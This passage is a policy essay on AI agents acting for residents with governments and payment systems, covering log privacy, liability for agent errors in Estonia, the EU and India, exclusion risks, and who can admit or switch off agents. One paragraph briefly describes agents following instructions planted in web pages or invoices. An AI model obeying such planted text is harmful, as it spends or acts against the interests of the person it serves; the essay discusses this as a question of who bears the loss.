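A record of what an agent did can reveal nearly as much as the records it read. If Alice's agent makes forty requests a month, its log grows by 480 entries a year. Each entry might contain only a time, a service and an action, but entries for a cancer clinic in March, a notary in April and the pension office in May suggest fairly clearly that she is seriously ill and putting her affairs in order.

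An agent also leaves more log entries than a person would, since it may check for a letter every morning and hand parts of a job to other agents. The agent provider, the login service and the tax office each have a reason to keep their own copy of these entries. Estonia's X-Road spreads its logs among the agencies that exchange the data, which is better than one central log, though all of a person's entries use the same personal code.

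A simple way to make agents accountable is to require them to identify the person they act for in every request. SpruceID's *When an AI Agent Acts on Behalf of a Resident* warns that this would turn every contact with government into a "surveillance event" and create a lifelong profile of the resident. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials to governments, recommends them as the remedy. With selective disclosure, the agent would prove that a verified resident had authorised it without revealing which one.

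This works only for some requests. An agent can ask whether a household with two children would qualify for housing support without naming anyone. But the office can't pay the benefit without knowing whom to pay, and a tax return is useless without a name. The realistic aim is for each service to know only its own part of Alice's affairs, and for any intermediaries to know even less.

### Three ways to limit the joining

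The surest way to stop a provider from collecting the joined file is never to send it the records. The agent could run on Alice's phone, which would fetch the clinic's invoice and the bank payment, fill in the return, and send only the finished form to the tax office. But a phone can run only small models, which make more mistakes on tasks like a tax return, and someone who loses the phone loses the agent's memory unless it is backed up elsewhere. Many products would also pass the harder questions to a server, so an inspector should check any claim that processing stays on the device by recording everything the phone sends while the agent does a sample return. Where a server is unavoidable, specially protected hardware can process a request without letting the operator read it, but people have to trust the maker of that hardware.

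Alice could also use a separate agent for each area. A health agent would read the invoices and pass the tax agent a single figure, say 1,240 euros of deductible treatment. The tax agent wouldn't learn what the treatment was for unless the tax office later asked for proof. Each agent could have its own identifier, made the way Austria's are, so that the health and tax systems couldn't match the two.

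This separation fails if both agents come from one provider that bills Alice through one account. It works only with two providers, or with rules that make one provider keep the two sets of data apart, and outsiders would find it hard to check that the provider was following those rules. Using two agents is also less convenient, and most people will probably prefer one assistant that remembers everything. Estonia's plan to start with one agent per person could strengthen that preference.

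The logs need a different solution, because a supervisor has to be able to spot an agent that files 300 false claims in a day, and an investigator may need to find its principal months later. Neither needs to see Alice's name in the ordinary run of things. A log could work like this:

1. Each month the login service draws a new random code for each of Alice's mandates. Log entries show the code and the date, without her name or the exact time.
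2. The login service also encrypts her identity with a public key and attaches the result to each entry. It adds fresh random data every time, so that two sealed copies of her name never look alike.
3. At the end of the month it deletes its table of codes.
4. The private key that opens the sealed names exists only in two halves, with two different bodies.

For the halves, the designers pick a random string *K*₁ as long as the key *K* and compute

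*K*₂ = *K* ⊕ *K*₁

The data protection authority might hold *K*₁ and a court *K*₂. Either half alone is random digits, and combining the two with the same operation gives back *K*. The supervisor can see that 300 claims came from one code, but learning whose code it is requires both bodies to agree. Whoever opens the seal should do so inside protected hardware that opens only the requested entries, because a body that saw the whole key once could read every name from then on.

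Mäeker would rightly object that the scheme slows down urgent investigations. A court could hold its half ready for emergencies and review each use afterwards. The scheme also protects people with unusual lives less well. In a district with one dialysis clinic and a dozen patients, a neighbour who works in an office with access to the records could guess who a patient is from a monthly code that appears at the clinic three times a week.

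Alice needs a readable copy of her own entries to notice when an agent does something she never asked for. Estonia's data tracker gives people a similar record of officials' queries about them. But such a list names every organisation she deals with, so it should stay on her phone, and a general-purpose agent that gets her login shouldn't also get the list.

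## Handling errors, disputes and people who are left out

Alice may learn from her copy of the log that an agent did something she never asked for. To get her money back, she also has to show how the mistake happened. Several organisations, including the agent provider, hold the records that could show this, and the provider may be the one at fault.

### What has to be on record

Suppose Alice tells her agent to claim her medical costs on her tax return. The clinic's invoice is for 1,240 euros, but the agent enters 12,400. Alice approves the filing on her phone and gets too large a refund, and a year later the tax office asks for the money back with interest. These records would settle who should pay the interest:

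| Record | What it shows here | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Alice asked for her medical costs and gave no figure | Agent provider |
| What the agent read | An invoice for 1,240 euros | Agent provider; the clinic has the original |
| The agent and its version | Which model entered the figure | Agent provider; the tax office may have logged the version |
| The mandate | The agent was allowed to draft this return | Login service or register |
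| The action | A claim for 12,400 euros | Tax office |
| The human approval | When Alice approved, and the exact text she saw | Login service |

The text she saw matters because a prompt that showed only the total refund gave her little chance to spot the extra zero. If the record showed only "approved", she would look more careless than she was.

The agent's provider holds the records that are hardest to replace but has the least reason to keep them. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute, because a model can answer the same question differently and the provider may have retired that version by the time a dispute arises. Estonia's tax board generally has three years to reassess a return, so keeping records for a month would be too short there.

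Keeping every conversation for three years would create the kind of file about Alice that the last section warned against. She could instead keep the instruction herself and attach only a hash of it to the return, computed the same way as the European wallet's hash.

In a dispute, Alice could produce the instruction and the random value used to make the hash, and the tax office could check that they match the hash. Neither she nor the provider can substitute a more convenient wording. But the hash doesn't show what she meant by "medical costs", and if she loses both the phone and its backup, she loses her evidence.

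Google's payment protocol aims for a similar unbroken trail from the user's intent to the payment. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) argues that existing law can decide who is responsible for an agent, and that what is missing is proof of what the agent was allowed to do. GLEIF wants to extend its own company identifiers to supply that proof, so it has a stake in this conclusion. The paper seems right about cases where an agent had no authority. But Alice's agent had authority and used it badly, and there is little law on such cases.

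India's payment rules also leave a gap when an agent buys the wrong thing. NPCI already requires an online way to raise disputes about delegated payments by devices and software, with deadlines and compensation for failed transactions, according to Mondaq's *Enabling Delegated Payments on UPI Rails*. But a purchase of the wrong item is a successful transaction. BW Businessworld's *India Eyes AI-powered UPI Payments As NPCI Develops Protocol For Agentic Transactions* describes a planned protocol that would check that an agent is legitimate, what it may do and how much it may spend. NPCI would therefore have good evidence of the agent's mandate but none of what the user told it to buy. People in the industry expect chargebacks and dispute resolution will have to change, as Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol* reports.

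### Who bears the loss

India has new rules on this, though their drafters had fraud in mind and not agents. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions* (2026) announced them in June for seven types of bank, and they apply from 1 January 2027. The version for small rural banks, the Reserve Bank of India's *Regional Rural Banks* (2026), divides the losses from a fraudulent payment according to whose failure caused it:

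- If the bank was negligent, the customer gets all her money back.
- If the fault lies elsewhere in the system, such as with a payment app, she gets it all back provided she reports it within five days.
- If she was negligent, she bears the loss until she reports it, and the bank bears any loss after that.

The bank has to prove that the customer is liable, which helps Meera a great deal because she can't inspect anyone's systems. *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Economic Laws Practice, covers the parallel rules for commercial banks.

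Negligence includes giving a PIN or password "to another person, whether intentionally or otherwise". It isn't clear whether an AI agent counts as another person, but a bank would surely say that the company running the agent does. Meera is therefore much safer adding an agent through UPI Circle than giving it her PIN.

She would still get some money back if she had shared the PIN and a fraudster used it. For one year, the rules provide compensation for individuals who lose up to 50,000 rupees through their own negligence. A person who lost 20,000 rupees would receive 85%, or 17,000, with 13,000 coming from the Reserve Bank and 2,000 from each of the two banks involved. She can claim this once in her life, and only if she reports the fraud within five days to both her bank and the national cybercrime service.

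In Estonia and the rest of the EU, the payment services directive requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose at most 50 euros unless she committed fraud or was grossly negligent. A bank's record that someone used her card or login doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. She can also withdraw her consent to a series of payments, and any later ones then count as unauthorised. Estonia's version of these rules is in its Law of Obligations Act, which a government bill on preventing financial fraud would amend. Parliament sent the bill to a second reading in June, according to the Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026).

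None of these rules mentions agents, so the answers below are partly inference.

| What went wrong | India, from January 2027 | Estonia and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the instruction but stayed within its limits | Probably the customer | Probably the customer |
| Text that the agent read deceived it | Unclear, but the bank must prove that the customer is liable | The bank, if the payment counts as unauthorised |
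| It exceeded a limit that the bank was meant to check | The bank | The bank |
| It exceeded a limit that only the agent knew | Probably the customer | Probably the customer |
| It paid after the customer had cancelled it | The bank, once she has reported a fraud | The bank, once she has withdrawn consent |

The last row doesn't show a problem that arises in India. Cancelling an agent isn't the same as reporting a fraud, so if Meera removes it at 10.00 and it pays a shop at 10.04, the rule on later losses may not help her. She could argue that the payment was unauthorised, but the outcome would depend on whether the bank, the shop and NPCI all have reliable records of when the cancellation and the payment happened. A rule that a cancellation counts as notice to the bank would remove the doubt.

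Deception is harder to handle. An agent may follow instructions planted in a web page or an invoice as if they came from its principal. The Indian definition of fraud covers a thief who uses the customer's credentials and a customer who approves a payment under coercion. In this case Meera's agent used its own credentials and nobody coerced her, so she would have to show that the payment was unauthorised or that some intermediary was at fault. The definition of an intermediary ends in "etc.", which leaves room for agent providers, but it would be better to name them.

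Who is responsible when an agent exceeds a limit depends on where the limit was set. If Meera's bank lets through more than her UPI Circle limit, the bank's system failed. If the agent spends more than the 2,000 rupees a week that she mentioned only to the agent, the bank sees a valid payment. Under ordinary rules on representation, people are generally bound by a representative who appeared to have authority, even if the representative ignored private instructions. A court may well treat software the same way, since the shop couldn't have known about the weekly budget.

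Meera and Alice are least protected when an agent simply misunderstands them. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses such as a wrong payment or a tax penalty. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. That leaves Alice with her contract, which her provider wrote. If she bought goods online, she can usually return them within 14 days, so an agent's mistaken order does less lasting damage than a misfiled tax return.

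Forkast, a technology news site, describes a proposal in India that whoever controls a step should be liable when it fails. Banks would be liable for authentication failures, and payment companies for failures in carrying out payments. By the same logic, the agent provider would be liable for the agent's misreadings, since only the provider can change the model.

There are decent objections to this. People give vague instructions and then regret the result, and a provider that had to pay for every regret would raise its prices or make its agent ask about everything. Someone who runs an open model at home has no provider to claim from. A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. When a customer disputes an action, the provider must produce the instruction and what the agent read, or pay. This borrows the Indian rule that puts the burden of proof on the bank. It also gives providers a reason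 to keep good records, or to help customers keep their own, without making providers liable for customers' bad decisions.

The tax case is different because Alice was never entitled to the extra refund, so she can fairly claim only the interest and any penalty. The Estonian agent-code bill is meant to tie an agent's actions to a particular person, so the tax board would come to her first, and she would have to pursue the provider herself.

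### About 790 disputes a day

UPI carried 23.66 billion payments in July 2026, according to Payment Expert's *UPI agents could soon make payments on users’ behalf* (2026), or about 763 million a day. In November it was 824 million a day. Take 790 million as a round figure between them, and assume that agents make 1% of the payments and get one in 10,000 of those wrong:

790,000,000 × 0.01 = 7,900,000 agent payments a day

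7,900,000 ÷ 10,000 = 790 wrong payments a day

Both rates are assumptions. Nobody has published an error rate for agents on UPI, and one in 10,000 is a tenth of the rate used earlier to show why India might wait. At that earlier rate, one in 1,000, there would be 7,900 errors a day. The number of disputes would also differ from the number of errors, because some customers won't notice a wrong payment and others will dispute a correct one.

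If a bank employee needs two hours to collect the records and decide a case, 790 cases a day would take about 200 full-time staff across the country. India's banks could manage that, but the average UPI payment is about 1,260 rupees, so many cases would cost nearly as much to investigate as they are worth. Outlook Money's *Who pays when a digital fraud takes place* (2026) reports that banks have 30 days to resolve a fraud complaint. The rules for rural banks allow 45. If cases stayed open that long, 24,000 to 36,000 would be pending at any time.

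Refunding small sums without much inquiry would be cheaper. Refunding all 790 would cost about a million rupees a day, or 13 paise (roughly a seventh of a US cent) for each agent payment. Agent providers could pay this into a common fund. This could encourage false claims, since people soon learn which refunds nobody checks. Limiting claims per customer would help, as would charging each provider according to its own agents' record.

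Agents' mistakes also tend to happen at the same time. Suppose one provider handles a quarter of agent payments, and a faulty update makes one in 100 of its payments go wrong. That would cause nearly 20,000 bad payments in a day, 25 times the normal load. If every payment includes the agent's version, a bank can find the affected customers and refund them before they complain. Otherwise, each customer has to prove the fault separately.

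People also have to notice an error in time. The Indian rules require a text message for every payment above 500 rupees, but banks can choose whether to send one for smaller payments, which agents will probably handle first. Five days is a short time to notice an error for someone who uses an agent to avoid thinking about routine purchases such as groceries.

### What happened when ration shops demanded fingerprints

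A dispute process helps only people who managed to use the service. In 2016 the Indian state of Jharkhand began requiring people to confirm their identity with a fingerprint, checked against Aadhaar, before collecting subsidised food. The aim was to stop dealers from selling the grain elsewhere and recording it as delivered.

For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) compared two groups of sub-districts. The state agreed to bring in the fingerprint machines early in 87 sub-districts, chosen at random, and later in the other 45. About 15 million people in the area lived on rations. The researchers surveyed households about what they had received and compared their answers with what the government had sent out.

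On their own, the checks didn't reduce theft. The average household got about as much food as before but had slightly more trouble getting it. Households that hadn't yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less.

The theft fell in 2017, when the state began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should have left and sent him that much less. But some dealers passed the cut on to their customers. The evidence for this second stage is weaker because the state changed the rule everywhere within a short period, so the researchers had to compare areas before and after the change. Over the whole reform, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point. If all of them lived in the area of the experiment, they made up 10 to 13% of the people it covered.

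The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute the lesson in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. They call the summary by Muralidharan and colleagues misleading because, in their view, the deductions from dealers didn't last long and the reform still brought hardship without benefit. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their reading. The two sides disagree about whether a few months of lower theft count as a success, but both accept that genuine recipients lost food because of the checks.

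An earlier reform that the same researchers studied went better. Andhra Pradesh gave people biometric smartcards for collecting pensions and public-works wages. Less money went missing, and people did not lose access. One difference is that the state kept paying people who had no card. Muralidharan and colleagues' review of both cases lists built-in safeguards first among its policy suggestions.

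Neither study involved AI agents, and nobody proposes to withhold food from people who don't have one. But people could be excluded in the same way Jharkhand's poorest were. Once most returns and claims arrive through agents, an office has good reason to design for them. It can ask for forty documents, because agents can handle the extra work, and close a counter that fewer people visit. Its fraud software may flag forms typed by hand for extra checks because they are unusual. If 95% of Estonians used an agent, the other 5% would be about 65,000 people, many of them without one because their affairs are complicated or they can't manage the technology.

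An average would hide the people who lose their benefits, as it nearly did in Jharkhand, where the typical household noticed little. An office should count the people who used to get a benefit and now get nothing, and compare the losses among people with and without an agent. It could also start in some places chosen at random, as Jharkhand did. Otherwise it may never learn whether the new system caused the losses.

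### A right to reach an official

On 17 June 2026 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a law on automated administrative procedures, in which the state's own software makes the decision. The vote was 46 to seven, with two abstentions. Agencies were already issuing decisions automatically, but no law set clear limits. People must now be able to learn the reasons for a decision and how to challenge it.

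The last changes are in the minutes of the Riigikogu Constitutional Committee, *Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjoni istungi protokoll nr 171* (2026). A party to a case or an applicant has the right to personal contact with someone acting for the authority and to be heard, and the authority must tell them about that right. The committee also decided that the authority may automate a decision that requires discretion only if a specific law allows it. The authority could therefore automate a car tax bill that follows a formula, but it would need a specific law to automate a decision about how much help a family needs.

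The opposition party Isamaa wanted a flat ban on automating the use of discretion or the interpretation of vague legal terms, but lost the committee vote six to one. The University of Tartu's law faculty had objected in February, in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), that the draft's effects on fundamental rights had received too little attention.

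In slides on the case law, Estonian Supreme Court judge Pilving describes permits that the Environmental Board's system issued automatically. Nobody had programmed it to consider the special requirements of protected green areas, and the court declared the permits unlawful. He concludes that an agency may automate standard decisions, but a human official must decide complex or unusual ones. The state also can't blame the program, because an automated decision is an administrative act like any other.

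Someone who challenges an automated decision needs proof of what it said and when the authority made it. An e-seal is a digital stamp that ties a document to an agency and records the time. The justice ministry explained that many decisions start as database entries, and that the system adds the seal only when someone downloads a document. The committee chairman worried that the seal's time might then differ from the time of the decision. Parliament's text now requires a seal on automated decisions, except where the law lets the authority announce them informally.

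Agents complicate the right to speak to a human official. If the tax office sends its notice to Alice's agent, and the agent files it away as routine, she never learns that she could have spoken to someone. The office should also send any refusal and the notice of her rights directly to her. The right also has to belong to Alice, not her agent, because an agent could ask for a meeting after every minor decision, and a few thousand agents doing so would fill officials' diaries. It is reasonable to let the agent book the appointment but expect Alice to attend.

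In a worse case, an agent files a claim, a program rejects it, the agent appeals, and another program rejects the appeal, all without a person reading any of it. A simple safeguard is to require an official to decide the first appeal whenever the original decision was automatic, whether a person or an agent lodged the appeal.

### Routes that don't need an agent

Under the EU's wallet regulation, people must be free not to use the wallet, and services may not restrict or disadvantage those who don't. This wording is worth copying for agents, but "disadvantage" needs a measure. If an agent gets an answer in six minutes and the paper form takes six weeks, the right to use paper does people little good, so the law should also set a deadline for the paper route.

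India's payment system, UPI, lets people with basic phones pay by calling a number, and the money moves between the same banks as when someone uses an app. A benefits office could likewise accept claims by phone, at a counter or through an AI agent, and put them all in one queue. With separate queues, service tends to become unequal because managers watch the busiest one.

Many people will want a human helper. India has hundreds of thousands of Common Service Centres, mostly small village shops whose owners help neighbours apply for documents and benefits. An owner who uses an AI agent could help far more people in a day. But if she logs in as each of 300 villagers, the records will show that they all filed for themselves, and an error the agent repeats on every form will look like 300 separate mistakes. Each villager should give her a mandate for one task, on paper or with a fingerprint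 if necessary, and the log should name the villager, the helper and the agent.

The fingerprint check then needs a fallback, as Jharkhand showed. When a scan fails, the helper should be able to record the failure, confirm the person's identity another way and carry on. Someone can review the exceptions the following week, after the person has received the food or pension.

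## Judging who holds the power over agents

A paper form protects people whose agent can't help them, but it doesn't settle who decides whether the agent may work at all. The principal, the agent provider, the shared system operator, the relying party and the state each control part of that decision, and their titles don't reliably show how much. For example, a regulator may have no technical means of stopping an agent that an app company can block overnight.

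A more reliable method is to take each party in turn and ask whether it can:

- admit an agent to the system
- refuse it a particular service
- limit what it may do
- watch what it does
- alter it, for example by changing its model
- switch it off

The next question is who can overrule that party, and how long this takes. Powers that exist only in the technology count as much as legal ones. For example, Estonia's Information System Authority can't read the queries on X-Road, but it can remove a member from the system, which would stop every agent that needs that member's records.

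### Four systems compared

In this table, "provider" means the agent provider.

| Power | Estonia (planned agent code) | India (UPI) | China | European wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | The state, by issuing a code | Payment companies now; NPCI under its planned register | The industry ministry, for phones; registration providers, for codes | Nobody, since wallets are for people and organisations |
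| Refuse | Each service | Merchant, bank or NPCI | Each app | The user, at each release |
| Limit | The principal, through permissions | The principal, under NPCI's ceilings | The user, within what each app allows | The user; the register entry of the service that asks |
| Watch | The provider; each service, for its own part | The provider; NPCI, for every payment | The provider; each app; the police ministry's platform, for network-number checks | The provider, if it handles the data; each service |
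| Alter | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Switch off | The principal; the registrar | The principal; the bank; NPCI, if it can recognise the agent | Any app, for itself; registration providers, by revoking the code | The user, by refusing; registrars, for services that ask for data |
| Overrule | Courts and parliament | The Reserve Bank and courts | Ministries over companies; little independent check on ministries | National courts and the EU's top court |
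| Evidence | Thin, because the bill may change | Good on spending limits, thin on the register | Good on refusals, thin on pressure behind the scenes | Very thin, with hardly any daily use |

Some entries are inferences. Critics of the Estonian bill have focused on how an agent would prove its identity, but it is a guess from the design that the registrar could switch agents off, since whoever issues a code can normally cancel it.

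In all four systems, the provider can alter the agent. Only China has asked for an expert review before major updates, and only for phones and other devices with built-in agents. Elsewhere, a company could replace the model behind many mandates at once without telling the state or the services that accept them.

Speed matters a great deal in the row on overruling. NPCI postponed its agent protocol the evening before launch because the Reserve Bank had not cleared it. Something already running is much harder to reverse. In the United States, the ruling against DOGE's use of personnel files came 21 months after the access began.

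### One registrar, one switch

With the single linked code that Ilves described, Alice could stop all her agents with one call after a break-in, but an official could stop them the same way.

The state already used a switch of this kind in 2017, when it suspended the ID cards with the faulty chip. It warned the public that time, and people with Mobile-ID could still log in.

Cancelling one person's agent code would be much less visible. Daily Baltic describes the planned shared register as a way for the authorities to check whom an agent is acting for. A body with that register and the power to cancel codes could stop a journalist's agents while her own login kept working. She might see only error messages and blame the software.

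Having several registrars helps only if an agent needs approval from just one of them. Suppose three bodies each wrongly turn away 2% of sound agents, independently of one another. If Alice's agent needs all three approvals, the chance that at least one body refuses is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

If any one approval is enough, all three have to refuse, and the chance is

0.02³ = 0.000008, or one in 125,000.

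ByteDance's phone assistant needed approval from the ministry, the user and each app, so any one of them could block it. Estonian logins need only one of an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. Having several registrars protects people much better against clerical mistakes and commercial grudges than against a hostile government, which may be able to instruct all of them at once.

### When the state supplies the agent

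Diia, the Ukrainian government's public-services app and website, has two AI tools. An assistant on the website has answered questions since autumn 2025, and by June 2026 it had received 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people. An agent in the phone app launched on 14 May 2026. At launch, it could issue residence records for adults and children and pay traffic fines.

Ukraine's digital ministry says 3 million people used the Diia app's agent in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. That is a large number for a country at war, but it is the ministry's own figure, reported by a small outlet, and it doesn't measure how often the agent made mistakes or how many people would have managed as easily with the old menus.

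Estonia has moved more slowly. Bürokratt, its network of chatbots on public agencies' websites, grew out of a February 2020 vision paper. By May 2025 the state had spent more than six million euros on it and ten public bodies were using it, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025). The government's chief data officer counted 18 that October. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in a continually updated policy database, gives 22 "service environments" in March 2026, which may not be quite the same unit as public bodies.

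| | Diia.AI | Bürokratt |
|---|---|---|
| What it does now | Answers questions, issues residence records, pays traffic fines | Answers questions in plain Estonian and passes hard cases to staff |
| Usage | 3 million people in the app agent's first month | 22 public-sector service environments |
| Planned next | Voice control in the app by the end of 2026 | Filing applications and making bookings |

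Bürokratt answers questions but doesn't carry out tasks, so it isn't yet an agent in the strict sense. A case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, was written with AI assistance. It finds few measured results so far but reports that joining is cheap, at about 150 euros a month for hosting plus charges for language models. The effort goes into tidying up the information the chatbot draws on. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* dates the start of work on personalised agents to 2026.

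A state that supplies the agent has every power in the power table. It can admit, refuse, limit, watch, alter and switch off the agent, and it also runs the office the agent deals with. This creates a conflict of interest even if the state acts in good faith. The launch functions of Diia's agent included paying a traffic fine but not contesting one. Similarly, a tax office's agent might fill in the form very well but look less thoroughly for deductions.

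State agents also have advantages. They can be free, they have no advertisers, and they are available to people a private company wouldn't bother to serve. Governments don't always favour their own products, either. In November 2026 Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs assessed popular AI apps and told people to avoid three of them. It put the state's own Bürokratt on the "yellow" list of apps to use with caution, beside ChatGPT and Claude, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026).

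Such restraint depends on the government. Russia is also developing a national AI assistant on its public-services portal, Gosuslugi, according to Интерфакс Россия's *Шадаев* (2026). A 2023 law lets the state deliver military call-up papers through the same portal. A user there would have good reason to wonder what else her assistant reports, and nobody independent could check for her.

The simplest protection is letting people use another agent for the same task. If Diia's residence records were available only through Diia's agent, or if the ordinary menus fell into disrepair, the state would become the only supplier even without a law making it so.

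### A company that runs public payments

India has a third arrangement. NPCI, a not-for-profit company owned by Indian banks, writes UPI's rules and handles the payments, and one of its subsidiaries makes a competing app. If its register of agents goes ahead, NPCI will also decide whose software may make payments.

Keeping this job outside a ministry has some value, because a minister who dislikes a company would have to go through the Reserve Bank or pass a law to act against it. But people have little control over NPCI. Meera can complain to her bank if a payment goes wrong, but her bank can't put a rejected agent on NPCI's list, and voters can't remove NPCI's board.

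NPCI also wants to use more AI itself. Dilip Asbe, its chief executive, hopes that fraud detection, credit and voice sign-up will take UPI from 750 million payments a day to a billion, according to *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (Stan, 2026). Agents pay at odd hours and in quick bursts, as many thieves do. A fraud model could therefore block a legitimate agent that the register had admitted, and Meera would need to know whether the block came from the model or the register.

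On paper, NPCI is powerful enough to discipline any company that uses its system. Its record with the largest apps suggests otherwise.

### Two apps and a cap

PhonePe and Google Pay together handled 77% of UPI payments in October 2026. Older reports often give a figure above 80%, which is out of date.

| Share of UPI payments | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
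| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| All others | 14.9% | 23.0% |

In November 2020 NPCI ruled that no app may start more than 30% of UPI payments, measured over the previous three months. It gave apps already above the limit until the end of 2022. In December 2022 it extended the deadline by two years, and in December 2024 by another two, to 31 December 2026. People aware of the matter expect a third extension, probably a shorter one, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026), but NPCI hadn't decided by the end of November.

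They linked the delay to the merchant discount rate, a fee that shops would pay on UPI transactions. The fee was supposed to come back, and smaller apps were counting on the income to win customers.

To comply with the 30% cap today, PhonePe would have to lose 15.1 percentage points of market share and Google Pay 1.9. Together that is 17% of all UPI payments, or about 140 million a day at November's volume, and the other apps would have to grow by nearly three-quarters to absorb them. If recent trends continued, Google Pay would reach 30% around the middle of 2027 and PhonePe, which has been losing only 1.3 points a year, in about 2038.

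The planned enforcement is gentle, because an app at the limit must stop signing up new users but can keep its existing ones. If PhonePe's existing users kept paying at today's rate, total UPI volume would have to grow by half before PhonePe's share fell to 30%. Those users will probably pay more often, so the fall would take longer.

PhonePe's founders think the worry is misplaced. Sameer Nigam, its chief executive, argues that 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI and that PhonePe's market share doesn't stop anyone else from pursuing them. His co-founder Rahul Chari says the apps are completely substitutable because they all reach the same banks. They have a fair point that customers are free to leave, but an outage is still a concern, because PhonePe handles about 15 million payments in an average hour and people find out they need a second app only when they are trying to pay.

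Chari's point would be much weaker for agents. Moving to another UPI app mostly means linking the same bank account again, but someone who changes agents may lose preferences the old agent had remembered for years and have to grant every mandate again. A provider with an early lead would probably keep its customers more easily than PhonePe has.

The cap also doesn't cover agents. It counts payments by the app that starts them, so one AI company could place half of the country's agent orders through five different UPI apps while each app stayed under 30%. India would notice only if it measured shares by agent provider, which it can't do until payments carry a label that identifies the agent.

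### Open systems or a single gate

People who work on these systems disagree about which concentration of power is more dangerous. Some think the state should build public systems that any agent can use, because otherwise private companies will decide whose agents work. Others think a public system that everyone must go through is the greater danger.

Liivak belongs to the first group. He expects agents to use government services whether or not governments are ready. He wants identity, delegation and audit built into the shared systems so that third-party agents can use them safely, and he thinks the state shouldn't try to regulate each AI system individually.

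The Agentic State, an initiative Ilves co-founded in 2025 to study AI agents in government, takes a similar position. Specialists from Germany, Estonia and the World Bank contributed to its first white paper, and Ukrainian officials, including then digital minister Mykhailo Fedorov, contributed to the expanded version. In *Украина входит в топ-5 стран, экспериментирующих с "агентным государством"* (2026), Ilves says inaction is the main risk. He argues that criminals already use agents for cyberattacks and to impersonate people's relatives and colleagues, so states need to be able to verify both people and machines reliably. He also imagines agents combining public and private services like Lego bricks.

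Private companies would find it harder to become gatekeepers if every public office accepted any agent with a valid mandate. An AI company would gain nothing from an exclusive deal with the tax office, and a customer who disliked her provider could leave without losing access to public services.

Both men have a stake in this. Liivak's employer builds such systems. Ilves used to advise Ukraine's digital ministry, and since October he has been in charge of public-sector AI adoption on Estonia's Eesti.ai council, according to Деловые ведомости. His less convenient remarks therefore carry some weight, such as that Ukraine is ahead of Estonia in many respects, that no country has yet made the full change, and that wanting to be first is mostly marketing.

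Digital rights groups argue the opposite, though mostly about identity systems and not agents. Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 objected to China's network number because it could give the police ministry control over people's online lives. In Europe, epicenter.works objected to gaps in the wallet's privacy rules. Much the same worry applies to agents. Once every service relies on one identity system, whoever runs it can exclude a person with a single decision, and a future government inherits the system and its records.

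UPI is the best test of the first view, and the results are mixed. Any approved app can connect to every bank, so customers can switch apps without changing banks, and the smaller apps' share has grown by half in two years. But after a decade of open access, two companies still handle more than three-quarters of the payments, which suggests that people may not leave a gatekeeper even when an open system makes it easy.

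China complicates both sides' arguments. Private companies refused the Doubao assistant, which is what the first group fears, and the ministry then backed the right to refuse. So a government that controls the rules may not use them to make companies admit agents. Rights groups feared that the network number would shut people out of the whole internet. It remains officially voluntary, and no such exclusions have been documented, but this is weak reassurance because few people in China could safely publish the evidence.

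The American and Estonian cases show what can happen when a government wants more than the rules allow. The US Privacy Act was in force but didn't keep DOGE staff out of the personnel files. Estonia's parliament backed away from pooling 11 registers only after the president refused to sign the law, so the outcome depended heavily on one person.

A state bent on abuse can already freeze bank accounts and cancel passports, so a defender of public systems could argue that it doesn't need a register of agents. The register does add little power at first, but it adds more as people come to depend on agents, and it gives officials a list of which software acts for whom.

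On balance, a compulsory registrar seems more dangerous than a private platform that can refuse agents. If WeChat rejects someone's agent, she can still use the app herself, but if the only registrar rejects her, she has no alternative, and a court may take years to help her. In a country with working courts, private companies will probably refuse far more agents than the state does, but each refusal will usually do less harm. This is an argument for public systems that any agent can use but nobody is required to use.

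### Agents from abroad

Part of the argument in India over the UPI cap is about nationality. Google is American, and the American retailer Walmart owns most of PhonePe. In September the politician Randeep Surjewala argued that the government should have charged dominant foreign companies 50 to 100 million dollars a year to take part in UPI, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026). In the opinion piece *UPI-MDR*, the retired general Singh (2026) prefers sharing fee revenue according to market share, which could help smaller and Indian-origin apps.

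Either proposal would move money without changing who controls the system, and India already has most of that control. India regulates the banks that hold the accounts, and NPCI runs the connections between them. If Google left tomorrow, its customers would face about a week of disruption and then switch to another service.

The most capable agents come from American or Chinese companies and usually run on those companies' servers. If Alice files her taxes in Estonia with an American agent, the provider can monitor, change or switch off the agent, and the US government may be able to order the provider to do any of these. Estonia can only refuse the agent, and can't keep it running if the provider switches it off.

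Public offices have the same exposure. When the National Audit Office of Estonia surveyed public bodies for its 2025 overview, 35 of the 48 that replied were using or had used ChatGPT, and 17 named Microsoft's Copilot. Only seven said they used no foreign AI tools.

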